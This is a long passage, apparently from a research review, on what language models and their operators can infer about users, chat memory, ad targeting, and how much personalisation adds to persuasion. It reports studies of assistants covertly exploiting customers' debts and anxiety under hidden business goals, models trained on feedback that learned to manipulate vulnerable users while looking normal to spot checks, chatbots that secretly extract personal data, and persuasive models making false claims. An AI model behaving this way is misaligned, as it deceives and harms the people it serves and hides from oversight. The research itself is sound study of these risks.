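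*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) studied models that condense what they have read into a running summary made of numbers. A separate program estimated the ages of 300 writers from these numbers alone. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The writers were the invented people in SynthPAI, so real people's ages would probably be harder to estimate. If a company deletes a text but keeps the summary, the summary could still reveal something about the writer.

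These internal estimates normally disappear with the conversation, but memory, a feature that saves notes about a user for later chats, creates a lasting profile. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 notes from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 volunteers, mostly in the United States and Europe, and found that for 96% of the notes, the preceding message contained no request to remember anything. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 notes from 766 of Zaman and Garimella's volunteers and similarly found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% without a request.

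According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, but should not save sensitive ones, such as health information, unless the user wants it to. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found health notes in 35% of their participants' accounts. About half of all notes described something psychological, mostly wishes and goals. One recorded that the user was sometimes lonely despite having friends and family. A language model classified the notes, and it agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time on personal data, so these shares are approximate.

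Zaman and Hoque rated 3.6% of the notes and 3.6% of the original conversations as high risk, so their figures do not support their argument that memory keeps a disproportionate share of the riskiest health details. Memory may still increase the danger, because it gathers scattered remarks in one short list that is easy to read or steal.

Dash and colleagues also used a language model to check how well the notes matched the chats. It classed 77% of the notes as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had written, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana.

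A stored memory can match the chat and still be false about the user. Another user asked for a more interesting job for a character in a story they were working on, and the memory then recorded the character's new career. No published audit has compared stored memories with independently known facts about the users.

Both audits cover an older version of the feature. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "dreaming", a background process that combines information from many conversations. This could correct errors by comparing chats, or it could draw broader conclusions from old mistakes.

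### Chat data in advertising

Chats have begun to influence which ads people see. Meta announced in October 2025 that from that December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and ads to show them. For example, it said, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. The company said it would not base ads on conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation or ethnic origin. The change did not at first apply in the EU or the United Kingdom.

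OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest subscription. It said it would match ads to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allowed it, to past chats. It promised to keep ads away from health, mental health and politics, and to give advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

Under these rules, advertisers still learn nothing about individual users, but the system that decides who sees which ads gets much better information than page visits provide. Meta's list of excluded topics does not include money troubles, so someone who asks its assistant how to pay off three credit cards could start to see ads for debt relief.

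### Who can read whose text

Meta and OpenAI can read what hundreds of millions of people write to them, but a manipulator outside these companies can read much less. Anyone can read public posts, but many come from accounts without a real name, and some people never post. Even a perfect inference about a Reddit user is of limited use to someone who cannot contact that user or link the account to a person.

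An outsider can also set up a chatbot to draw personal information out of the people who talk to it. Staab and colleagues simulated this with a GPT-4 chatbot that chatted pleasantly while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and location. A second copy of GPT-4 played the users and was told not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still guessed 59% of them correctly, though its 68% accuracy for sex was not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

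*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment with 502 participants in which chatbots designed to draw out personal details succeeded in doing so. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that people who try to remove revealing details from their messages often don't fully succeed because the task is tedious.

The owner of such a chatbot must first attract users, which limits how many people it can reach, but ordinary businesses already have visitors. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 websites that run AI chatbots from outside suppliers, many of them for customer service.

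### Assistants with something to sell

A business that runs its own assistant does not need to infer a customer's weakness if the customer mentions it. Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants use such remarks against customers. In one of their 540 invented scenarios, an airline passenger asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and adds that money is extremely tight. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When given hidden instructions from the airline to promote the voucher, the model cited the passenger's tight budget as a reason to take it.

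The researchers asked each of 15 models which option it preferred, and kept only the scenarios in which it had a clear preference. They then made the other option the hidden goal, so that a rise in recommendations for it would come from the instructions. Customers mentioned one of four weaknesses: anxiety, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. Each message had a matching version that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". The researchers used two other language models to judge whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure.

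Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal. For the nine open models, the share of replies that favoured the goal option rose from 14% without instructions to 54% with them.

To test whether the models singled out weak customers, the researchers compared how much the instructions changed the replies to each twin. If the hidden goal made 28 more replies in 100 use "money is tight" as a selling point, and 18 more use "money is not an issue", the effect of the weakness would be 10 points. Averaged over the open models, the effect was 10.4 points for lack of money and 6.7 for anxiety. The models did not target customers for lacking knowledge or having nobody to ask.

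These figures come from the version in which the instructions mentioned only the option to sell, not the customer's feelings or finances. Without instructions to do so, the models usually told people short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment, and offered anxious people relief. When the instructions promised points for a sale and asked the model to consider the customer's fears, the effects rose to 15.8 and 11.6 points.

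Newer models were not consistently better. Gemini 3.6 Flash had effects of about 20 points for both weaknesses, while GPT-6.1 Sol almost never pushed the goal. GPT-5.4 mini pushed it in 31% of replies but used lack of money less often than its opposite. Developers can evidently build assistants that refuse to exploit a customer, but not all have.

The customers were invented, and each conversation had one question and two options. The study measured what the assistants wrote, which real customers might have ignored. The two judging models also agreed less often on whether a reply exploited the customer than on whether it pushed the goal, though their shared verdicts matched those of human checkers in 96% of cases.

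A model can learn to pick out vulnerable people even if no business has given it a hidden goal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. In some runs, only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. The users were simulated, and companies normally train on a mixture of signals, but the result suggests that a spot check of ordinary conversations could miss the problem.

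Checking conversations afterwards only partly works. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise pushes that exploit the customer, and the best one was right 83% of the time when it read both the customer's message and the reply. Detecting whether a business had ordered the push was harder. When the instructions told the assistant to hide its goal, programs trained only on open sales pitches did little better than chance, and two human judges were right in 56% and 66% of 50 cases. A regulator reading complaint transcripts might therefore see that an assistant had exploited someone's debts but be unable to tell whether the business had asked for it.

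## How much a message gains from fitting its recipient

Jiang and colleagues measured what sales assistants write, not whether it works on real customers. Other researchers have measured how much more a message changes people's minds when it fits them. In most of these experiments, participants first gave their own age, politics or personality, so the persuader had almost no false information. The results therefore show roughly how much a nearly perfect profile of this kind would add to a message's effect. A company that has to guess the same traits would usually gain less.

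### What the fitted message competes with

Suppose people's support for a policy averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The best generic message raises it to 58, and a message fitted to each reader raises it to 59, so personalisation adds one point, an eighth of the generic message's effect. Now suppose researchers instead compare the fitted message with one written for the opposite kind of reader, which raises support only to 55. The fitted message then looks four points better, but no campaign would deliberately send the mismatched one.

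Some of the best-known evidence for a gain comes from comparisons of this second kind. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies from 2024 in which OpenAI's models wrote messages to match people's psychological profiles. In the first study, 120 people compared an iPhone ad written for outgoing people with one written for reserved people, and the more outgoing they were, the more they tended to prefer the ad for outgoing people. This shows that a matching ad beats a mismatched one, but not that either beats an ordinary ad.

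Only the last of the four studies used generic ads for comparison. The researchers already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and an ad for Nike shoes, fitted to their most pronounced trait. People who saw the fitted Rome ad first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic ad first. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both ads, the difference was $58. For the shoes, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The generic ads came from a one-line prompt, so they were probably not the best ads that could be written for everyone. Also, nobody had to pay the price they named.

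In their first experiment, Meguellati and colleagues showed 400 people ads matched to their personality, one written by a language model and one by a human expert. Participants preferred the model's ad 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. Since there was no generic ad for comparison, the experiment couldn't show whether matching helped. In a second experiment, with 800 people, the ads used appeals that work on people in general, such as expert endorsement or scarcity, and participants chose the model's ads 59.1% of the time. The model beat the experts only with these general appeals, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

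The most quoted figure in this field comes from Salvi and three colleagues (2025), who had people debate political questions online with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and gender. With these facts, it had 81.2% higher odds of persuading its opponent than a human debater had. That increase would turn an even contest into one that GPT-4 wins about 64 times in 100.

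Later papers sometimes get the comparison wrong. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, gives the 81.2% as the increase over a persuader without personal data. The figure combines two possible advantages, being GPT-4 and having the data. Separating them requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. Salvi and his colleagues tested both versions, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists each one's result against humans, with 300 participants for each. Groups of that size can reveal only a fairly large difference between the two versions. The rest of the literature doesn't settle how much the data helped GPT-4 either. Across seven studies, Hölbling and colleagues found that language models and humans were equally persuasive on average, but the results varied widely.

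Tappin and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring the gain from personalisation itself. They tested a set of political ads in advance and used machine learning to choose which ad to show each group. Fitting the ad to one trait helped, but fitting it to several traits added nothing. A campaign may therefore get most of the gain from one well-chosen fact about each person.

### Changing political opinions

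Larger experiments have found much smaller gains. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts reported in 2024 that political messages a language model had tailored to their readers were hardly more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found much the same in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), which ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each.

One experiment was about immigration and the other about how schools and teachers should handle politics in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's stated view. Some people read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 wrote after receiving their age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, job, education, home town, party and ideology. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which had also received these facts, and a control group read or chatted about board games.

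Most treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, and the fitted message did no better than the generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a gain of one point, about a third of the generic message's effect.

Argyle and colleagues also had a language model summarise the main argument of each GPT-4 message in one sentence. The summaries for the fitted and generic messages largely overlapped, so GPT-4 had changed the wording but kept much the same argument. The simplest explanation for the small gain may be that the strongest arguments for a policy are the same for most people, so a generic message already contains them.

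The most precise estimate comes from experiments published in *Science* in December 2025. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to British adults about 707 political positions. The paper reported 76,977 participants, a count that a 2026 correction revised. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

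The researchers tried three ways of personalising. In the simplest, the model received the person's starting rating and their written explanation of it. In the second, they trained the model on earlier conversations, along with this information and nine other facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. In the third, a separate model used the same information to predict which of several possible replies would persuade that person most, and the chatbot sent that reply.

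Without personalisation, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points (likely range 0.22 to 0.64), a gain of about 5%, and no single method added more than one point. A gain this small is compatible with the finding of Argyle and colleagues, because their experiments could not have detected it.

The chatbot with personal data had better information than a broker could sell, since people had explained in their own words why they held their view. But the comparison may understate the gain from fitting a message to its recipient, because the chatbot without personal data could still read what people wrote during the conversation and answer their objections. The 0.43 points are therefore the gain from knowing something about the person in advance, not the full gain from adapting to them.

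### What adds more than personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much other changes to the persuader affected its persuasiveness. Some involved post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from its main body of text.

| Change | Points without it | Points added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
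| Using ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 8.6 | 3.50 | 41% |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.60 | 52% |

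Personal data added the least to persuasiveness, although on commercial models picking the best reply added hardly more. The two largest gains came from the way OpenAI had trained GPT-4o and from talking to people instead of sending them a text. Neither requires knowing anything about the person beforehand.

The instruction to use facts worked better than seven other approaches, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. On that estimate, knowing the person's politics and reasons added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims. David Rand, a senior author of the paper who also worked on a companion study in *Nature* about voters' views of candidates, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*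 (2026) that the models persuade by making many factual claims for their side, and that these claims aren't necessarily accurate.

The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying does not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a version of Meta's Llama told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. But people who talked to the most persuasive models still heard more false claims. If manipulation includes deception, a chatbot that gives everyone the same many claims, some of them false, can manipulate people without profiling them.

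The researchers estimated that a system combining the best model, instructions, training and personalisation would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They estimated that about 30% of its factual claims would be false. They could not say how many people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes outside a paid survey.

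For single messages, a larger model doesn't help much either. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 720 messages from 24 models on almost 26,000 people in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024). The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

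Whether a 5% gain is worth having depends on what the data costs. In the figures from Neumann and colleagues, targeting with broker data more than doubled the price of display ads, and a message that is 5% more persuasive would not come close to covering the extra cost. But a platform or chatbot company that already has the data can use a language model to write a version for each person at almost no cost, so even a small gain may be worthwhile.

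### Fitted ads on Facebook and Instagram

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys, where people are paid to read the messages. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a 2026 conference paper, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues instead ran ads fitted to their audience on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. They had three language models write ads for *Guardian* articles, aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over, and then chose the best ads for one travel article.

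The ads used three kinds of fitting. Some matched the tone to the group, for example with informal language for young adults. Others introduced a theme that the article did not contain, such as nostalgia for older readers. The rest emphasised a part of the article that might appeal to the group, so an ad about hiking might stress physical challenge for men and scenery for women. The researchers compared these with a generic text and a picture-only ad. Each version reached about 480 to 820 people over three days.

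They measured engagement, such as likes, shares, comments and saves, but not link clicks or purchases. The table shows the share of people reached who engaged with each ad.

| Group | Picture only | Generic text | Fitted tone | Added theme | Fitted emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
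| Aged 55 and over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

El Fraihi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from fitting the text, and a fitted tone significantly reduced engagement among older adults. Adding up the groups in the table gives an engagement rate of about 22% for the fitted ads and 21% for both the generic text and the picture alone. That difference could be due to chance, but the test could also have missed a real gain of two or three percentage points.

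For women, whether the fitted ads look better depends on the comparison. All three look clearly better than the generic text, but no better than the picture without any text. The generic text seems to have put some women off, and the fitted texts seem only to have avoided doing so.

These percentages do not measure persuasion alone. Meta's testing tool assigns each version to a separate group of people, but its algorithm then shows the ad to those in the group it predicts will respond. One ad may therefore have done better because it reached people who were more likely to respond anyway. Fitted ads also cost slightly less per response in most groups, so Meta's system seems to have favoured them.

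The researchers then surveyed 800 people from the same four groups about the generic ad and the three fitted ads. When asked which ad appealed to them personally, 37% to 42% of men, women and young adults picked the generic one, more than picked any other. Yet the generic ad had done no better than the others in the live test. Older adults guessed that people like them would prefer the fitted tone, which had reduced their engagement in that test. Surveys of which ad people prefer, like those behind several of the positive results, are therefore a poor guide to how people respond to ads in their feeds.

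In a third test, the fitted texts changed who saw the ads. El Fraihi and colleagues ran the ads without choosing an audience, so Meta's system alone decided who would see them. The picture without text went to an audience that was 63% male. Adding a text with a tone meant for women lowered the male share to 54%. A text that emphasised what might interest young adults raised the share of people aged 18 to 24 from 41% to 49%. But two of the three texts for older adults cut their share of the audience from 14% to 8%, perhaps because Meta's system already predicted that older people would ignore the article.

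Personalised wording may therefore matter more for finding an audience than for convincing it. The experiment covered only age and gender, so it is not known whether a seller could use personalised wording to reach people in debt.

### Giving away real money

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave Americans a ten-cent bonus that each person could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Everyone first read a short social media post for each charity. Some posts were generic, some fitted the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and others fitted a different kind of reader. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half.

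Fitted posts did better than generic ones in the second experiment, with 642 participants, but not in the first, with 658. One difference is that students trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts in the first experiment, while in the second ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and earned more if their posts raised more. Caffier and colleagues also found that GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones in both experiments.

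### Why the results differ

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz (2026) propose a framework for sorting such studies in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the framework sorts them by how researchers obtained the personal information, what type of information it was, how they turned it into a message, and how the message reached people. Teeny and Matz are more optimistic about personalisation than the large political experiments suggest. Kellogg Insight describes the common theme of the research as individualised messages performing better. But Teeny thinks that, for now, AI is more useful for targeting ads than for personalising messages.

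The type of information probably explains part of the disagreement. Teeny considers age and gender too broad to be very useful, and expects more from people's values and preferences. The field test on Meta used only age and gender and found little effect. Argyle and colleagues also used mostly background facts, and acknowledge that harder-to-obtain information might have worked better. But better information is not enough by itself, since the chatbots in the *Science* experiments had people's opinions and their reasons for holding them, and still gained less than one point from personalisation.

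The gain also depends on how well the model uses the information. Most studies fit the message to a single trait. In pretests for the Rome ads, the researchers gave ChatGPT several traits at once, and it wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of combining them. Current models may do better, because that was an early version of ChatGPT and the newest models in the political experiments date from the first half of 2025.

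The gain from fitting a message also depends on its topic. A weekend in Rome can mean museums, nightlife or quiet walks, so an ad can offer each reader a different trip. Sports shoes leave less room for this, which may be why the fitted ads did worse there. With a political question, everyone is considering the same policy, and facts that support it seem to persuade most people to a similar degree.

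Researchers also measure different outcomes. In the studies of ads written by ChatGPT, fitting the ad to the recipient raised people's ratings of it more reliably than it raised the price they said they would pay. On Facebook and Instagram, where people could scroll past, fitting had no clear effect on engagement. This suggests that ratings overstate the gain, although none of these experiments measured ratings, engagement and purchases for the same people.

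The gain also shrinks as the generic message improves. A generic ad written from a one-line prompt is much easier to beat than a message GPT-4 writes when told to be as persuasive as possible, and messages that campaigns have tested beforehand would be harder still to beat. The gain is smaller again in conversation, because a chatbot with no personal data learns about the person as they talk.

Finally, nearly all the experiments took place in a single sitting. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, but this figure is for the whole effect of the conversation, not the small part that personalisation added. An assistant that talks to someone every day for a year could learn which arguments have worked on them. Argyle and colleagues suggest that repeated contact might change minds more than their short exchanges did. These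 experiments cannot rule out a much larger gain from personalisation in that situation.

### A chatbot that reads the body

The largest gain in any recent experiment came from information that no ordinary profile contains. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a study in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the signals.

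In the first two conversations, people did not know that the chatbot could receive this data. They rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data. People moved at least one step towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data, compared with 12 of 46 without it.

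On a 100-point scale, 0.57 points would be about 9.5, more than twenty times what personal data added in the *Science* experiments. But the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 18. All the participants came through university channels, and each argued about topics they had chosen.

It is also unclear whether the body signals caused the difference. When Wei and colleagues switched off the data, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. With the data and instructions, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. People may simply have found a chatbot that asked fewer questions more convincing. Giving the chatbot the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate would have separated these explanations.

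Telling people about the sensing seemed to be of limited help. In the last two conversations, after the researchers had explained it, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage from the data fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but their opinions did not clearly move any less. These conversations always came last, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings. One participant knew about the sensing but could not tell what the chatbot was doing with it.

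## What wrong profiles do to the persuasive effect

A company that buys or infers its profiles will send some of its tailored messages to the wrong people, and those messages may persuade less than a general one. How often a profile has to be right for tailoring to work better overall depends on how much persuasive effect a correct match adds and how much a wrong one takes away.

### The break-even point

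Let G be the personalisation gain from a correctly fitted message, in points, and L the number of points that a wrongly fitted one loses compared with the best single message. People without a profile get the general message, so they change nothing. The average over everyone is then:

average gain = (share right × G) − (share wrong × L)

If the sender has a label for everyone, personalisation produces no net gain when the share of correct labels is L / (G + L), where G is the gain from a matched message and L is the loss from a mismatched one. If the loss equals the gain, more than half the labels must be correct for a net gain. If the loss is three times the gain, more than 75% must be correct.

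Suppose that the gain from a correct label (G) and the loss from a wrong one (L) are both 1 point. The brokers' label "male" was right 42% of the time in the 2016 tests, so the average gain is 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16 points, and the sender would do better sending everyone the same message. Google's gender labels for logged-in users in 2014 were right for 74% of people, wrong for 8% and missing for 18%, so the average gain is 0.74 − 0.08 = 0.66 points. One point is a high estimate, since personal data added less than half a point in the largest political experiments.

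Google's blanks did not lower its average in this calculation, because random guesses in their place would have gained as much as they lost. If a miss lost more than a match gained, those guesses would have lowered the average.

### Several traits in one message

Errors add up quickly when a message depends on more than one trait. Suppose a profile has five traits, each right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. All five are right for 0.8⁵ = 33% of people. If a single wrong detail spoils the message, the average gain with G = L = 1 is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.34, compared with +0.60 for a message that uses only one trait.

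Errors often fall on the same people, because a profile matched to the wrong person is wrong about most things at once. Suppose 10% of profiles belong to somebody else and are wrong on all five traits, and each trait in the other profiles is right 89% of the time. Each trait is still right about 80% of the time overall, but all five are right for about half of people, instead of the third expected if errors were independent.

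A message may also keep some of its effect when a detail is wrong. If each correct trait adds 0.2 points and each wrong one subtracts 0.2, the average gain is +0.60, however the errors are spread. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) provides evidence for this kind of gradual loss. British participants rated political ads and were scored on the Big Five trait of openness to new experiences. The further an ad's predicted appeal was from the reader's own score, the less persuasive the reader found it. For each standard deviation of distance, ratings on a five-point scale fell by about 0.07 to 0.08 points with real Facebook ads and 0.03 with ads that ChatGPT had rewritten. However, the analysis fitted a straight line, so it could not have revealed a sudden collapse beyond some distance. The studies also had no general ad, so they measured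 G and L only in combination.

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can recover from a wrong guess. Suppose it starts from the brokers' gender label, corrects half of its mistakes early on, and then gets the full gain from those people. It would have the right gender for 71% of people and the wrong one for 29%, and the loss of 0.16 would become a gain of 0.42.

It is less certain whether chatbots correct themselves like this. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes experiments in which a persuader tried to steer people between policy proposals. In one, the researchers assigned each person preferences, such as liking safety and disliking speed. As the title indicates, the models' success did not come from careful planning around what the other person knew and wanted. In their experiment with body signals, Wei and colleagues did not check whether the chatbot had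 read people's emotions correctly. Opinions hardened against the chatbot in six conversations with the signals and six without, so adapting to possibly wrong readings at least did not drive more people away.

### Experiments with false profiles

A few researchers have deliberately sent people messages meant for somebody else, which makes it possible to estimate L. In the donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues, each participant saw some posts written for their opposite. For example, an older, right-leaning, religious man saw posts for a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman. Real profiles are rarely wrong about everything, so this is close to a worst case.

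In the second experiment, a fitted post received 13.7% of a participant's bonus on average, a generic post 11.1% and a mismatched post 11.0%. Fitting a post gained 2.6 percentage points when the profile was right and lost 0.1 when it was wrong, so it would have raised more on average than using a generic post even if only 4% of profiles were right. In the first experiment, fitted posts raised no more than generic ones, and Caffier and colleagues report that mismatched posts raised less. That penalty was weak, though, and when they analysed the human and GPT-4.5 posts separately, none of the differences in donations could be distinguished from chance. All six posts also appeared on one page and competed for the same ten cents, which probably exaggerates any difference between them.

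Mismatching lowered people's opinions of the posts more than it lowered their donations. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts and 4.93 for its fitted ones. For posts by human writers, the three ratings hardly differed. GPT-4.5 may have tailored its posts more thoroughly than the human writers did, which would have made them seem stranger to anyone outside the intended audience. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers who doubt their data to send generic appeals.

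Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a larger test with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each person a 200-word argument on one of four political issues. Some people got a general argument, and others got one fitted to either one to nine of their real traits or the same number of false traits. The figures below show how many points each message moved support, compared with people who read nothing.

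| Issue | General message | Correct profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, a false profile halved the message's effect. A correct profile did not help, so even perfectly accurate profiling would not have made tailoring worthwhile in this experiment. Results varied considerably by issue. On digital privacy, messages based on a false profile worked as well as those based on a true one, so their effect did not depend on matching the reader. Adding more correct traits did not clearly help, so a sender who uses nine traits instead of one risks more errors for little or no benefit.

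These figures suggest that, at least in politics, a wrong profile reduces persuasion by more than a correct one increases it. If a correct profile adds 0.43 points, as personal data did in the *Science* experiments, and a wrong one subtracts 3.1 points, as it did here, profiles would have to be right about 88% of the time for personalisation to break even. Google's gender labels, which were right for 90% of the people it labelled, would add less than a tenth of a point. The brokers' label would lose 1.6 points. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation combines a loss from written messages with a gain from conversations, and a profile that is wrong only about gender would probably reduce persuasion less than an entirely false one.

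### Naming the group

The largest penalties come from messages that openly name their audience. Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, described an invented candidate for Congress named Williams to 2,500 Americans. Williams promised to work hard for the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives, and people rated how likely they were to vote for him on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third answered "not sure" and were excluded from the analysis.

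Latinos and union members were not clearly more likely to support a candidate when he named their group than when he named the middle class, and people outside the group were less likely to support him. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, which covers a later version of the research, reports that the Latino message reduced support among non-Latinos by about 25 points. Hersh estimated that 25% of the people whom campaigns target as Latino do not identify that way. With that error rate, the loss among non-Latinos would lower support across a campaign's whole list by about 6 points. The message would have to gain more than 8 points among the actual Latinos on the list to break even, but it gained roughly nothing. When Hersh looked himself up in a voter database that campaigns use, it listed him as an unmarried Protestant, although he is married and Jewish.

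Republican appeals to religious conservatives were the exception. The study estimates that born-again Christians were about 23 points more likely to support a Republican Williams who named religious conservatives, and everyone else about 30 points less likely. The appeal therefore breaks even at a hit rate of 30 / (23 + 30), or about 57%. Born-again Christians made up 32% of the sample, so the campaign would need a list with a lift of about 1.8, roughly that of the brokers' best age labels. The required hit rate may be lower in practice, because people whom a broker wrongly lists as born-again are probably more conservative than the average person who isn't born-again and would mind the message less.

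Hersh and Schaffner (2013) conclude in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* that the penalty from mistargeted voters is large enough to erase the gains from targeting.

### What recipients notice

GPT-4 had instructions to hide its tailoring, and it mostly succeeded. People who got a mismatched message were only 2.8 percentage points more likely than those who got a correctly matched one to say that it would persuade someone very different from themselves. The mismatched arguments therefore lost much of their force without most readers noticing anything wrong, perhaps because the arguments were simply weaker for those readers.

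People notice when a message gets a concrete fact about them wrong. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write simulated phishing emails (messages that trick people into opening a harmful link) to 180 American workers, using one of four amounts of detail. The simplest emails mentioned only the workplace, and the most detailed also used the person's name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Between the simplest and most detailed emails, average convincingness rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100, and the share of emails whose link people said they would open rose from 32% to 43%. The participants knew the emails were fake, so these figures measure how people judge a message, not how often they would fall for it.

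When participants explained their ratings, they cited how well an email fit their work 220 times as a reason to believe it and 109 times as a reason to doubt it. One email told a worker to bring lesson plans, which were not part of the job. Another mentioned a team of event coordinators that did not exist. The participants had entered the facts about their jobs themselves, so GPT-4o probably introduced these errors when it filled in the rest of the story. Even a perfect profile can lead to a wrong message if a language model adds details to it.

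*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports that nearly half of what personalised language models claim about their users is not based on anything the users communicated. Models that reported making fewer unsupported guesses tended to make more of them, so a sender who relied on a model's own confidence to decide when to be cautious could easily pick the wrong model.

An accurate inference can put people off too. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants found most of a model's inferences from their past chats accurate, but most participants also found at least one distressing. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. A manipulator who correctly mentions someone's debts could therefore put them off as much as one who gets the debts wrong. But knowing about the tailoring is not enough to protect people. In three studies reported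 in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), political ads fitted to the reader's personality kept an advantage even when shown with pop-up warnings.

### Senders who lose little by a miss

Candidates lose votes and shops lose sales when they offend people, but a fraudster usually loses nothing, because most people who ignore the message would never have paid anyway. Scammers also favour cheap, fast and often anonymous channels, such as text messages and email, according to *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), which draws on 102,054 reports of scams. With L close to zero, the break-even hit rate is also close to zero.

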